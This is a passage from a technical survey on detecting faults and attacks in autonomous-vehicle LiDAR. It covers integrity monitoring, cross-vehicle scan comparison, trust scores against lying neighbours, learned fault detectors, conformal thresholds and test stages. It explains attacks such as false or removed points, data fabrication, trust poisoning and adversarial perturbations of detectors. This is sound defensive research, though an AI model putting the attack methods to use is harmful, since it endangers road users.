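To set such a limit, a designer has to know how large the pose error could become without triggering an alarm. Integrity monitoring, a method from aircraft navigation, calculates the probability that the error exceeds a chosen limit while every test still passes. *Efficient integrity monitoring for KF-based localization* (Arana, Joerger and Spenko, 2019) covers systems that use a Kalman filter. Nagata and colleagues cite it as an example of monitoring that can detect abnormal behaviour but does not correct the pose.

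The calculation adds up the risk from each possible fault, and from normal operation without one:

risk = Σ P(fault i) × P(large error and no alarm, given fault i)

If a LiDAR develops a certain fault once in 100,000 hours of driving, and one in 1,000 such faults causes a large pose error without an alarm, the risk from this fault is one in 100 million per hour. The vehicle can rely on its pose estimate if the total risk from all faults is low enough.

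Neither probability is valid for a deliberate attack. The first describes how often a component fails by chance, but an attacker chooses when to attack, so during the attack this probability is 1. The second may be an average over many forms of the fault, but an attacker can choose the form that the test misses. Some monitors avoid the second problem by assuming the worst possible size of error for each fault. Even then, an attacker with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt would succeed against about one of every 1,000 vehicles that pass, and the result holds only if the attack resembles a fault on the designer's list.

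Hallyburton and colleagues' tests of object tracking show how much the effects of an attack can differ statistically from those of a fault. Their tracker used a chi-square test meant to accept 99% of healthy measurements. The attacker injected ten groups of false points over two seconds, gradually changing their distance so that a false car seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle. Eight of the ten groups produced detections that passed the test, and the tracker predicted a collision in just over a second. An equivalent test for a pose monitor would search for the largest error that false returns can cause without an alarm, given the width of the sector an attacker can control.

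## Comparing 3D scans between vehicles

Zhang and colleagues (2023) check one vehicle's 3D scan against a neighbouring vehicle's. Unlike the cameras and motion sensors on the first vehicle, the neighbour's LiDAR is in a different place, so a laser aimed at one LiDAR usually misses the other. The method covers false obstacles, removal attacks and adversarial objects.

### From a scan to occupied areas

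Call the vehicle that runs the check A and its neighbour B. B sends its scan, its pose and the limits of its sensor's noise and resolution. A's software converts B's points to A's coordinates and processes both scans:

1. Remove all points that belong to walls and other structures on the map.
2. Remove the ground, meaning all points below a small height limit.
3. Group the remaining points using the boxes from A's object detector. Keep the points outside every box as leftovers.
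4. Project each obstacle's points onto the ground twice: straight down, and along the laser beam to where it would have hit the ground if nothing had stopped it.
5. Draw the smallest convex outline around all the projected points, and widen it by a margin.

The result is the obstacle's occupied area, which contains the obstacle and its shadow on the ground. The shadow's length follows from the heights of the sensor and the obstacle, as in Shadow-Catcher. For obstacles at least as high as the sensor, a designer has to end the area at the LiDAR's maximum range.

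The margin is the largest possible noise plus the largest gap between neighbouring points on an obstacle. With 3 centimetres of noise and beams 7 centimetres apart, the margin is 10 centimetres.

### The decision tree

Suppose a pedestrian stands between the two vehicles. A's LiDAR measures the side facing A, which B's LiDAR can't detect. A's points still fall inside B's occupied area because they lie behind the surface B detects. If the obstacle is false, B's beams pass through its supposed position, so B has no occupied area there and A's points fall outside.

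The software first tests the points in each box, then the points outside the boxes. In the removal attacks that Zhang and colleagues consider, the attacker places false points between the LiDAR and a real obstacle. The object detector doesn't recognise an object in these false points, so they remain outside the boxes.

| A's points | Position relative to B's occupied area | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
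| In a box | All inside | Real obstacle |
| In a box | At least one outside | False obstacle |
| Leftover | All outside | Removal attack, false points in B's full view |
| Leftover | Some inside, some outside | Removal attack, false points partly in B's view |
| Leftover | All inside | Removal attack out of B's view, or adversarial object |
| No leftovers | – | No hidden obstacle |

The tree can't distinguish between the two possibilities in the fifth row, because in both, all of A's leftover points fall inside B's occupied area. This matters little for safety, since the vehicle should avoid the area in either case.

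The labels are less reliable in ordinary traffic. The tree treats any leftover points as a sign of an attack, so an unmapped litter bin that the object detector doesn't recognise would raise an alarm. The test for boxed obstacles is also strict. If a real car produces 300 points and each has a 0.1% chance of landing outside the margin, the software will label the car false in 26% of scans.

Obstacles that block B's view cause another error. For each obstacle, the software calculates B's occupied area from B's points inside A's box. If a lorry stands between B and a real car, B has no points in the car's box and the tree labels the car false. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no obstacle stands in another's occupied area, which is often untrue in a city.

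### Why the intersection keeps real obstacles

Isolation doesn't depend on these labels. The software combines all of A's occupied areas, including those of the leftover points, and does the same for B. It then treats ground as unsafe only if it lies in both combined areas.

The intersection of the two areas contains every real obstacle in the places that both LiDARs cover. If B's LiDAR has a clear line to a point on such an obstacle, it has measured something within the margin of that point, so the point is in B's area. If something blocks the line, the point is in the shadow of whatever blocks it, which is also part of B's area. The same applies to A. False points in front of a real obstacle don't change this, because the obstacle is then in their shadow.

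A false obstacle in B's clear view is only in A's area, so the intersection of the two areas excludes it. The car behind the lorry stays in the intersection because it is in the lorry's shadow. The vehicle should therefore navigate using the intersection, even where the tree has labelled an obstacle false.

### Four simulated scenarios

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two vehicles 20 metres apart.

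| Scenario | Real pedestrian | False points in A's scan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 m ahead of A | None | No attack detected; pedestrian kept |
| False obstacle | None | Cylinder 8 m ahead, radius 1 m | False obstacle detected; no unsafe area left |
| Removal attack partly in B's view | 12 m ahead of A | Random points 8 m ahead, radius 1.3 m | Attack detected; pedestrian kept |
| Removal attack out of B's view | 12 m ahead of A | Random points 8 m ahead, radius 0.4 m | Attack detected; pedestrian kept |

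The last two differ because of the pedestrian's shadow. The pedestrian is 8 metres from B, and the false points are 12 metres from B in the same direction. The pedestrian is 0.6 metres wide, so the shadow is 0.9 metres wide at 12 metres. It covers all of the narrow cylinder, which is 0.8 metres across, but only about a third of the wide one.

In the third scenario, A's occupied area starts at the nearest false points, 6.7 metres ahead, and B's runs from the pedestrian back towards A. Their intersection keeps the pedestrian but also includes about 5 metres of empty road in front of them, so A would have to stop earlier than necessary.

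Each of the four scenarios is a single hand-placed arrangement, and Zhang and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They did not simulate a removal attack in B's full view or an adversarial object.

### Steering around the unsafe area

The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first command and then plans again. It tries to keep the car near the middle of its lane with little control effort while staying out of the unsafe area.

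The software describes that area by its straight edges. Let h(x) be positive when the car's position x is outside the area, and zero at its edge. Every command must satisfy

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_t)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to the nearest edge in metres and γ is 0.1, a car 2 metres away must still be at least 1.8 metres away after one step and 0.7 metres away after ten. It can approach the area but never enter it. Unlike the guarantee for the 2D drone, this one also covers obstacles that are not on the map.

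In one simulated drive, the car moved 9.3 metres forward and 1.8 metres sideways while avoiding an unsafe area. The guarantee holds only if some possible command meets the condition. If an obstacle first appears 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 20 metres to brake, no command meets it.

### One attack on one LiDAR

The method assumes that there is at most one attack and that a laser attack affects only one LiDAR. If two attackers put the same false obstacle into both scans, the intersection keeps it and the vehicle stops unnecessarily. A roadside mirror could have the same effect without a second attacker, because two LiDARs facing it would report a false obstacle at the same place.

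Some attacks remove measured data by moving returns below the sensor's minimum range. The slides for Zhang and colleagues' talk list as a fact that an attacker can't remove data, which is a more dangerous assumption. If such an attack hid a pedestrian from A, A's scan would contain neither the pedestrian nor any false points with a shadow. The pedestrian would be in B's area but not in A's, so the intersection would leave out a real person. Jamming could do the same if the scattered points land behind the pedestrian. A designer can prevent this by counting every direction without a trustworthy return as occupied.

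### Poses and timing

The comparison also needs accurate poses. If B's heading is wrong by 1 degree, a point 20 metres from B moves 0.35 metres sideways. Ignoring the margins, the two areas for a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide then overlap by only 0.15 metres. At 1.5 degrees they don't overlap at all, so the pedestrian disappears from the intersection.

Position errors can be larger still. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) puts the typical error of satellite positioning at 1 to 3 metres. Widening every occupied area by 3 metres would protect real obstacles, but it could block a narrow road and would let a phantom near a real object pass. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on the vehicles' positions, although *SLAMSpoof* showed that a laser aimed at the LiDAR can cause position errors.

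Pose errors also affect systems that merge data from several vehicles to detect objects. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026), the average precision of a system designed to tolerate errors fell from 0.634 to 0.589 when typical errors rose from 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees to 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees. *CoDS* (2025) reports that merged data sometimes gave worse results than a single vehicle's scan.

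Timing matters for the same reason. If the two scans are 100 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 10 m/s moves a metre between them.

### When a neighbour lies

Suppose an attacker controls B and sends a scan that shows bare ground where the pedestrian stands. B's occupied area doesn't contain the pedestrian, so the intersection is empty. The tree labels the pedestrian a false obstacle, and A may drive into a person whom its own LiDAR measured correctly. The comparison then makes A less safe than if it had used only its own scan. Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this attack if B has a valid identity.

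One protection is to never let a neighbour's data delete an obstacle from A's own scan. A would slow down for disputed obstacles instead. But then a phantom obstacle created by a laser would also slow A, which the comparison was partly meant to prevent.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* proposes a defence called CAD, in which each vehicle shares a flat map that marks the ground as free, occupied or unknown. Ground that a vehicle cannot see is marked unknown so that it is not mistaken for free ground. CAD looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, ignoring very small conflicts. It then merges the maps, giving priority to the vehicle's own map, and compares the result with the list of detected objects. A detected object in free space may be false, and an occupied place with no detected object may contain a real one.

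CAD also estimates how objects are moving, so it can adjust maps made at slightly different times. A map takes up about 10 kilobytes, while a raw scan of 100,000 points takes up about 1.2 megabytes at 12 bytes per point. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) considers raw scans too large to be practical to share.

The CAD paper's summary reports that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%. In the detailed simulation results, the detection rates for the individual targeted attacks are somewhat lower, at 81 to 84%. In recordings from three real cars on a test site, warnings came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. For false pedestrians, the false-positive rate rose to 14.5%, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects. CAD also requires at least one honest vehicle to have a view of the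 disputed place.

### Trust scores

CAD finds a conflict but can't always determine who caused it. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, therefore keep a trust score for every vehicle and every tracked object. A central computer works out which objects each vehicle should be able to detect, allowing for blocked views. It then compares this with the vehicle's reports and updates two totals, α for agreement and β for disagreement:

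trust = α / (α + β)

Disagreement can count more than agreement. If the agreement total α and the disagreement total β both start at 1, and disagreement counts three times as much, eight agreeing reports and two conflicting ones give α = 9 and β = 7. Trust is then 0.56, compared with 0.75 under equal weights. The software gives less weight to data from vehicles with low trust and flags doubtful objects.

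Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in three simulated attacks, each with four vehicles or roadside sensors. MATE removed 94% of the error that the attack added to the shared picture when one of the four reported false objects, and 76% when two did. They warn that MATE may fail if attackers coordinate their false reports or if too few participants observe the same place.

An attacker can also hide one lie among many honest reports. Suppose a vehicle correctly reports 19 objects in every scan but denies that one pedestrian is there. With the same weights, its trust settles near 19/22, or 0.86, however long the lie continues.

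*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, which gives each vehicle-object pair its own trust score. SABER uses a cumulative sum to find pairs with persistent conflicts, then checks those pairs against other vehicles' reports. A vehicle's lowest score limits its overall trust.

SABER was compared with MATE and two other defences, ROBOSAC and LUCIA. ROBOSAC looks for a group of vehicles whose detected objects agree with the receiving vehicle's own. LUCIA compares feature maps, the intermediate results of the object detector's neural network, which vehicles can share instead of scans. The table covers simulated attacks in which one vehicle altered its feature map to hide or add a single object for ten scans.

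| Defence | Hidden object: attacker flagged | Hidden object: honest vehicles flagged | False object: attacker flagged | False object: honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| MATE | 94.7% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| SABER | 85.9% | 1.3% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged attackers hardly more often than honest vehicles. Only SABER detected most attacks of both kinds with few false alarms. It may miss attacks that last only one or two scans, or that move from object to object.

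SABER also needs several honest observers. If an honest vehicle reports a pedestrian, an equally trusted one reports empty ground, and no other observer can see the spot, the software can't tell which report is false. Zhang and colleagues' two-vehicle comparison has the same problem whenever the neighbouring vehicle might be dishonest.

The receiving vehicle's own LiDAR may be the one under attack. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats no vehicle as trusted and compares each new set of detected objects with the last set accepted as correct. The similarity was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack, but those attacks disturbed many objects at once. If an attack removed only one pedestrian from a list of 20 objects and nothing else changed, the similarity would still be 0.95. The method also assumes that the first scan is correct.

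### Small shifts and blame for honest vehicles

An attacker can also exploit any tolerance for pose errors. Zhang, Zhang and Mao simulated a vehicle that falsified the data it shared, shifting a real car's position by up to half a metre per scan so that the car seemed to be moving into the victim's lane. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. In closed-loop driving simulations, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. The researchers' own defence, which examines the data around each object that matters for driving, detected 58 to 84% of the shifts with a false-positive rate of 5%.

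An attacker can turn these defences against an honest vehicle. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes objects designed so that a LiDAR-based detector finds them from one side but misses them from another. A vehicle on the side where the detector misses the object reports nothing there, and the defence attributes the conflicting reports to that vehicle. In simulation, MATE wrongly classed the targeted vehicle as untrustworthy in up to 88% of scenarios, compared with 13% with an ordinary object.

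One of these objects is a hollow structure with parallel panels. Beams from one direction pass between the panels, while beams from the side bounce back. Such an object could also cause errors when intersecting occupied areas. If A's beams pass through it, A has no occupied area there, so the intersection omits a real obstacle even though both vehicles are honest.

As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues have each vehicle first run the defence on its own data and mark doubtful regions, which the other vehicles leave out of its trust score. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%. The marked regions are also left out of the shared picture, so each vehicle still needs its own way to respond cautiously to whatever might be there.

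## Training a detector and choosing between it and a residual test

Most of the checks so far apply a rule that an engineer wrote, for example that a solid object blocks the beams behind it. A learned detector gets its rule from examples. This helps with faults that are hard to describe with an equation, such as a smear of oil on the sensor cover, but the quality of the examples limits how well the detector works.

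### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

A classifier learns from scans that already carry the correct label, such as "clean" or "mud". For a new scan, it outputs a probability for each label. Training usually adjusts the network to reduce the average of

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

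Recording real faults on the road is expensive and dangerous. Seong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid 3D Graph Convolutional Network and Transformer for Lidar Fault Detection*, therefore made their own. They recorded 7,000 normal scans with a 32-channel sensor and created 21,000 faulty ones by deleting points in three ways:

- *Channel failure*: 30 to 80% of the groups of points at similar heights.
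- *Global occlusion*: 30 to 50% of all points, at random.
- *Partial occlusion*: at least half the points in one to four sectors, each 25 to 45 degrees wide.

The network takes the 12,000 points nearest the sensor and combines the local shape around each point with the pattern of the whole scan. It labelled 96.25% of the validation scans correctly. On a separate test set, it recognised channel failures and global occlusions almost perfectly, but only 81.1% of partial occlusions.

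The choice of points mattered as much as the choice of network. A simpler network reached 67% with the nearest points, but only 31% with points spread evenly through the scan, when guessing among four equally common labels would give 25%. Spacing the points evenly hides the differences in density that reveal these faults.

Every fault in this study deleted points, so the results don't show whether the network would detect false returns or real damage. A shifted mounting or a small range error leaves the number of points unchanged, and a classifier trained only on deletions would probably miss both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a toolkit for injecting a wider range of faults.

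*ANZIL* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a 128-channel LiDAR with real water, mud, dust, salt water, oil or foam on its cover. The software turns each point cloud into a graph, and a neural network learns which connections between neighbouring parts matter most. Recall was 95.7% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.884, so precision was about 82%. The F1 score rose to 0.975 in places that were not in the training data. Classifiers rarely improve in new places, so those recordings were probably easier.

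The software discards every scan that it classifies as contaminated, so it detects dirt but doesn't isolate the affected returns. Discarding these scans removed at least 97% of those in which an object detector would have made a confident mistake. On a small computer designed for vehicles, the network took less than 5 milliseconds to run, but building the graph took about 200. That is slow for detecting a phantom object but fast enough for dirt, because dirt builds up gradually.

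Other classifiers identify the kind of dirt, which helps the vehicle choose how to clean the sensor. Wei, Quo and colleagues (2025), in *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet*, separated clean covers, mud and leaves with more than 99% accuracy after adding brightness to the network's input. *Development of technology to distinguish contaminants using LiDAR near-field point cloud* (2026) covers eight contaminants, using twelve measures calculated from over 22,000 kilometres of driving in the United States. A classifier can also check the result of scan matching. *FACT* (2025) estimates how badly two scans are misaligned after matching.

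A classifier has to choose among the labels it was trained on. If the training data didn't include jamming, it may label a jammed scan "mud" or even "clean". Simulated examples don't necessarily solve this. The five models in the MirrorGuard tests were trained in simulation and failed on a real sensor.

### Models of normal data

A detector can also be trained without faulty examples by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. When trained only on healthy data, it reconstructs similar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a fault score.

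Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, built such a detector for a robot in smoke-filled tunnels. It summarises every scan in twelve numbers. Six describe how many returns there are and how densely they fill the space, and two describe brightness. The others are the age of the scan, the movement of its centre, the robot's turning rate, and the distance between the positions estimated from LiDAR and from radar. The autoencoder takes the numbers for the last 100 scans, and the score is

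e = Σ (f − f̂)² / (12 × 100)

where f is an input value, in standard deviations from its healthy average, and f̂ is its reconstruction. If one of the twelve values stays three standard deviations from its reconstruction for all 100 scans, it adds 0.75 to the score. After ten scans, it has added only 0.075.

The LiDAR delivered about five scans a second, so the window covers 20 seconds. The software also averages the score over the latest 50 results. This prevents brief disturbances from causing alarms, but the method would be much too slow to detect a phantom in front of a car. A separate rule raises an alarm if no new scan arrives for 1.5 seconds, because the autoencoder can't score missing scans.

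In one smoke test, the robot switched from LiDAR to radar positioning after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR data stopped arriving. The error in the LiDAR-based position eventually reached kilometres. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out the six numbers about returns and density, the robot switched only 5 seconds before the data stopped. In two runs without smoke, it made no unnecessary switch. This is encouraging, but two runs give little evidence about the false-alarm rate over months of use.

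Unfamiliar data is not necessarily faulty. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) reports that reconstruction error alone does not reliably separate unusual objects from normal variation outdoors. The method therefore also uses patterns in the errors across space and time, and combines the result with a second branch that checks whether points fit a known category. Analysing the reconstruction errors revealed unusual objects that the category branch had missed entirely. A detector for sensor faults could similarly confuse normal variation with a fault if a robot moves from a plain warehouse to one with glass walls.

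### Combining many tests in a graph

A vehicle may run a dozen checks that give conflicting results. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a method for working out from these results which part has failed, and applies it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

The four monitored modules are the LiDAR, camera and radar object detectors and the program that merges their results. Each module outputs a list of objects, and the list can be wrong in three ways: an object is missing or false, its position is wrong, or its class is wrong. Each module also has one failure mode of its own, which makes 16 in total. A *diagnostic graph* connects each failure mode to the tests that might reveal it.

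The software compares each of the six pairs of lists in three ways, giving 18 tests. A test fails if the numbers of objects in the shared field of view differ, if two matched objects are at least 2.5 metres apart, or if their classes differ. One failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is probably wrong, but not which one. Antonante and colleagues infer the cause in three ways.

*Deterministic inference* looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. Let f_i be 1 if failure mode i is present and 0 if it is not. The software minimises

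Σ f_i, subject to Σ f_i ≥ 1 over the failure modes that each failed test covers

A further condition marks a module as faulty if its output is faulty. If the LiDAR's list disagrees with the other three lists, and those three agree, a fault in the LiDAR's list alone explains all the failed tests.

*Probabilistic inference* allows for unreliable tests. If p_d,i is the probability that failure mode i makes a test fail, and p_a,i is the probability of a false alarm when it is absent, then

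P(test passes) = Π (1 − p_d,i)^{f_i} (1 − p_a,i)^{1−f_i}

The software multiplies the probabilities of all the test results by the prior probabilities of the faults, and searches for the most likely combination of faults. The model, called a factor graph, learns its parameters from labelled examples. Suppose a test compares the LiDAR with the camera, with p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.02 for both sensors, and prior fault probabilities of 5% for the LiDAR and 10% for the camera. If the test fails, the probability is 52% that only the camera is wrong, 25% that only the LiDAR is, 21% that it is a false alarm and 3% that both are wrong.

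*Learned inference* uses a graph neural network whose nodes are the failure modes and the test results. Each failure-mode node starts with that mode's frequency in the training data, and each test node starts with "pass" or "fail". Neighbouring nodes exchange numbers over several rounds, and then the network labels each failure mode as present or absent. It is trained with the same kind of loss as a classifier.

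### When faults are distinguishable

If two different sets of faults can produce the same test results, no method can reliably tell them apart. Antonante and colleagues call a graph κ-diagnosable if this can't happen for any two sets of up to κ faults. Suppose each test compares two failure modes and can give a wrong result only when both are present. A graph with N failure modes is then κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

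- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Each failure mode appears in at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The first condition allows fewer than half the parts to be faulty, which is similar to the limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved for attacked sensors. The other two conditions require enough overlapping tests.

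The Apollo graph can distinguish up to five faults if every test is perfect, and up to three if a test may wrongly pass when everything it compares is faulty. If a test may pass whenever any fault is present, the number falls to zero, because every test might then pass despite a fault. The deterministic method in the experiments assumed tests of this kind, so it had no guarantee of distinguishing even one fault. An attacker who makes two sensors agree on a phantom can also cause a test to pass wrongly.

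### The measured comparison

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator through ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. They collected 1,650 sets of test results, used 80% for training and kept 165 for the final test. They also tried two simple rules. The first marks everything that a failed test covers as faulty. The second marks only the less trusted of the two modules, using a fixed trust ranking with radar first and the camera last.

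| Method | Correct labels, all 16 failure modes | Correct labels, modules only | Correct on whether any fault exists | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Blame the less trusted module | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Blame everything covered | 84.9% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

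The factor graph was best at identification, but it beat the ranking rule by only about 24 of 2,640 labels. It found 67% of the faults that were present, with a precision of 85%. Its accuracy looks higher because most failure modes are absent most of the time.

The simple rules detected faults better than the factor graph because they raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat the failure as a false alarm. A designer could therefore use a simple rule to detect a fault and the factor graph to identify it. Adding results from the previous moment raised the factor graph's identification accuracy slightly, to 93.6%.

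In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera failed to detect it. Over ten runs, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and the car needed about one second to stop. But in the run that Antonante and colleagues describe in detail, the alarm stopped for a while after the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and LiDAR both missed the deer, so their outputs agreed and every test passed.

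The tests contained no attacks and no real sensor data. Antonante and colleagues also derive a limit on the expected number of wrong labels, which adds a margin to the average measured in testing:

margin = N √(ln(2/δ) / (2M))

Here M is the number of test samples and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. With 16 failure modes, 165 samples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.7 labels, which is larger than the factor graph's average of one wrong label per sample. The limit also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as later use, but samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same drive are very similar.

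A later paper from another project, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a failure makes the planned path significantly more dangerous, so a missed car on the far side of a divided road would not stop the vehicle.

### Setting the threshold from clean data

The score of an autoencoder has no natural threshold, and it doesn't follow a chi-square distribution as an ideal residual score does. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold without assuming any distribution:

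1. Collect M clean scans that played no part in training.
2. Calculate their scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, δ.
4. Use the score at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 999 scans and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. A new clean scan's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the 999 scores. Ten of those gaps lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

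*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this rule to detect failures in robots. The "+ 1" matters most for small samples. With 100 clean scans, the rule selects the largest score, while an ordinary 99th percentile would select the second largest and allow about 2% false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a percentile without this correction, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate. Mukherjee and colleagues took the 99th percentile of scores from their training data. That threshold may be too low, because a network usually reproduces its training data better than new data.

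The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over many calibration sets. With any one set of 999 scans, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Allowing only one false alarm an hour at 10 scans a second requires at least 35,999 clean scans. An hour of driving provides that many, but successive scans are nearly identical, so they contain much less information than independent ones.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that this dependence breaks the guarantee, as do hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings. One remedy for the dependence is to treat each drive, not each scan, as one sample. If a designer takes the highest score from each of 99 similar but independent clean drives and sets the threshold to the largest of those scores, the chance of any false alarm in the next such drive is at most 1%. The designer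 has to calibrate again after a move to a new site.

Calibrating the false-alarm rate does not limit the number of missed attacks. A detector that gave every scan a random score would meet the 1% false-alarm target but catch only 1% of attacks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes earlier work that calibrates the miss rate instead, but this requires unsafe examples. For a LiDAR, those would be attacked scans, and the result would apply only to similar attacks.

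### Fooling the detector itself

An attacker can also target the learned detector. If they know the network, they can calculate how its score changes when each point moves, and then look for the smallest change δ to the scan x that avoids an alarm:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to score(x + δ) ≤ T

Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose the score depends on 1,000 points, each with three coordinates, and moving any coordinate by one metre in the right direction lowers the score by 0.1. Moving all 3,000 coordinates by 1 centimetre then lowers the score by 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3. Such a shift is smaller than the normal range error of many LiDARs, so a person looking at the scan would not notice it.

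Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that LiDAR point clouds are harder to attack in this way than images, but such attacks are becoming more common. The adversarial object on a car's roof is a physical example. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) presents another attack on LiDAR object detectors. Kim and Kaur also describe poisoning, in which the attacker adds a few altered examples to the training data so that a chosen pattern later triggers a mistake.

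Fault detectors are also vulnerable to attacks designed against them. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested two learned defences on data from industrial machines. One measured the statistical distance from normal data, and the other was trained on attacked examples. Both stopped a fixed attack but failed when the attacker adapted it to their thresholds. The paper's own check uses a physical limit of the machine, so designers can calculate in advance how far an attacker could go without triggering an alarm. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an attack that changes the readings of some sensors to influence a graph-based detector's results for others.

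How serious this is for a LiDAR depends on how precisely the attacker can control the points. The laser equipment tested in 2023 placed points with errors of about 10 centimetres, which is too imprecise to make changes of 1 centimetre. Malicious firmware can set every coordinate freely. A less precise attack may still work if the network is sensitive to a few easily added points.

Some attacks also give a detector no pattern to learn. Yoshida and colleagues point out that under jamming, false and true returns are statistically indistinguishable in the point cloud. More training therefore won't help a network pick out the true ones.

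### Choosing between them

A residual test needs a good prediction, and Goelles and colleagues caution that predicting a LiDAR's output requires very detailed knowledge of the surroundings. With a good prediction, the test needs little data. Higgins and colleagues simulated three distance sensors and set the alarm limit from the mean and standard deviation of the residual in 500 normal measurements. A learned detector needs far more examples but can detect faults that nobody has modeled.

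| | Residual test | Learned detector | Reason to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Noise measurements and a map or motion model | Thousands of scans, with labels for a classifier | The residual test can work from the first day while the vehicle collects training data |
| New site | Needs a new map; the sensor's noise may stay similar | May need retraining, and always needs new calibration | A rise in learned alarms without large residuals may mean that the surroundings have changed |
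| Guarantees | False-alarm rate if the model and noise are right; sometimes a limit on undetected error | False-alarm rate on similar clean data; none for new attacks | The residual test can limit position errors that the learned score ignores |
| Faults without a model | Detects them only if they disturb the prediction | Can learn dirt, smoke and other complex patterns | Each covers faults that the other may miss |
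| Computing cost | Very low if a Kalman filter already runs; higher with scan matching | From very low for a few summary numbers to hundreds of milliseconds for whole scans | The residual test can check every scan and the network every few scans |
| Explanation | An error in metres or degrees, often for a particular sensor | A label or score, often without a clear cause | The residual shows how large the error is, and the classifier suggests a cause |
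| Adaptive attacker | Must keep the false data consistent with the physical model | Can search for small changes that lower the score | The attacker has to satisfy both at once |

A residual test is the better starting point for a robot in a mapped building, or wherever the main concern is a wrong pose. A classifier is more useful for deciding whether to clean the sensor, because the faults are familiar and real examples are easy to make. A model of normal data suits detecting gradual deterioration when there are no labelled examples, if the surroundings don't change much.

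The simplest way to combine a trained detector with a residual test is to raise an alarm when either one does. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is at most 1%. Requiring both to agree would cause fewer false alarms, but an attacker would then need to fool only one. Mukherjee and colleagues instead include a residual, the distance between the LiDAR and radar positions, in their network's input. A diagnostic graph can include both kinds of test and identify the sensor that best explains the alarms.

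If a residual test and a trained detector each miss 10% of faults, and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%. That figure overstates the benefit of using both against an attacker, who can look for the cases that both miss. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes attacks on power grids that pass both a residual test and a neural detector. The attacker starts with false data that satisfy the grid's equations, then adds a small change that gets past the neural detector while keeping the residual low. An attacker who controls a LiDAR's firmware and knows both detectors could try the same.

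## Testing a detector against attacks

Designers can't determine by calculation alone whether a detector will withstand an attacker who knows how it works, so they have to test it. They usually start with cheap trials that anyone can repeat, then move to expensive ones that come closer to a real attack. The last stage is closed-loop driving, in which the vehicle acts on the corrupted data and its braking and steering change what the sensor records next.

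| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the threat model | Which attacks the results will cover | Whether real attackers will keep to it |
| 2. Collect clean drives | False alarms and lost real returns | How well the detector catches attacks |
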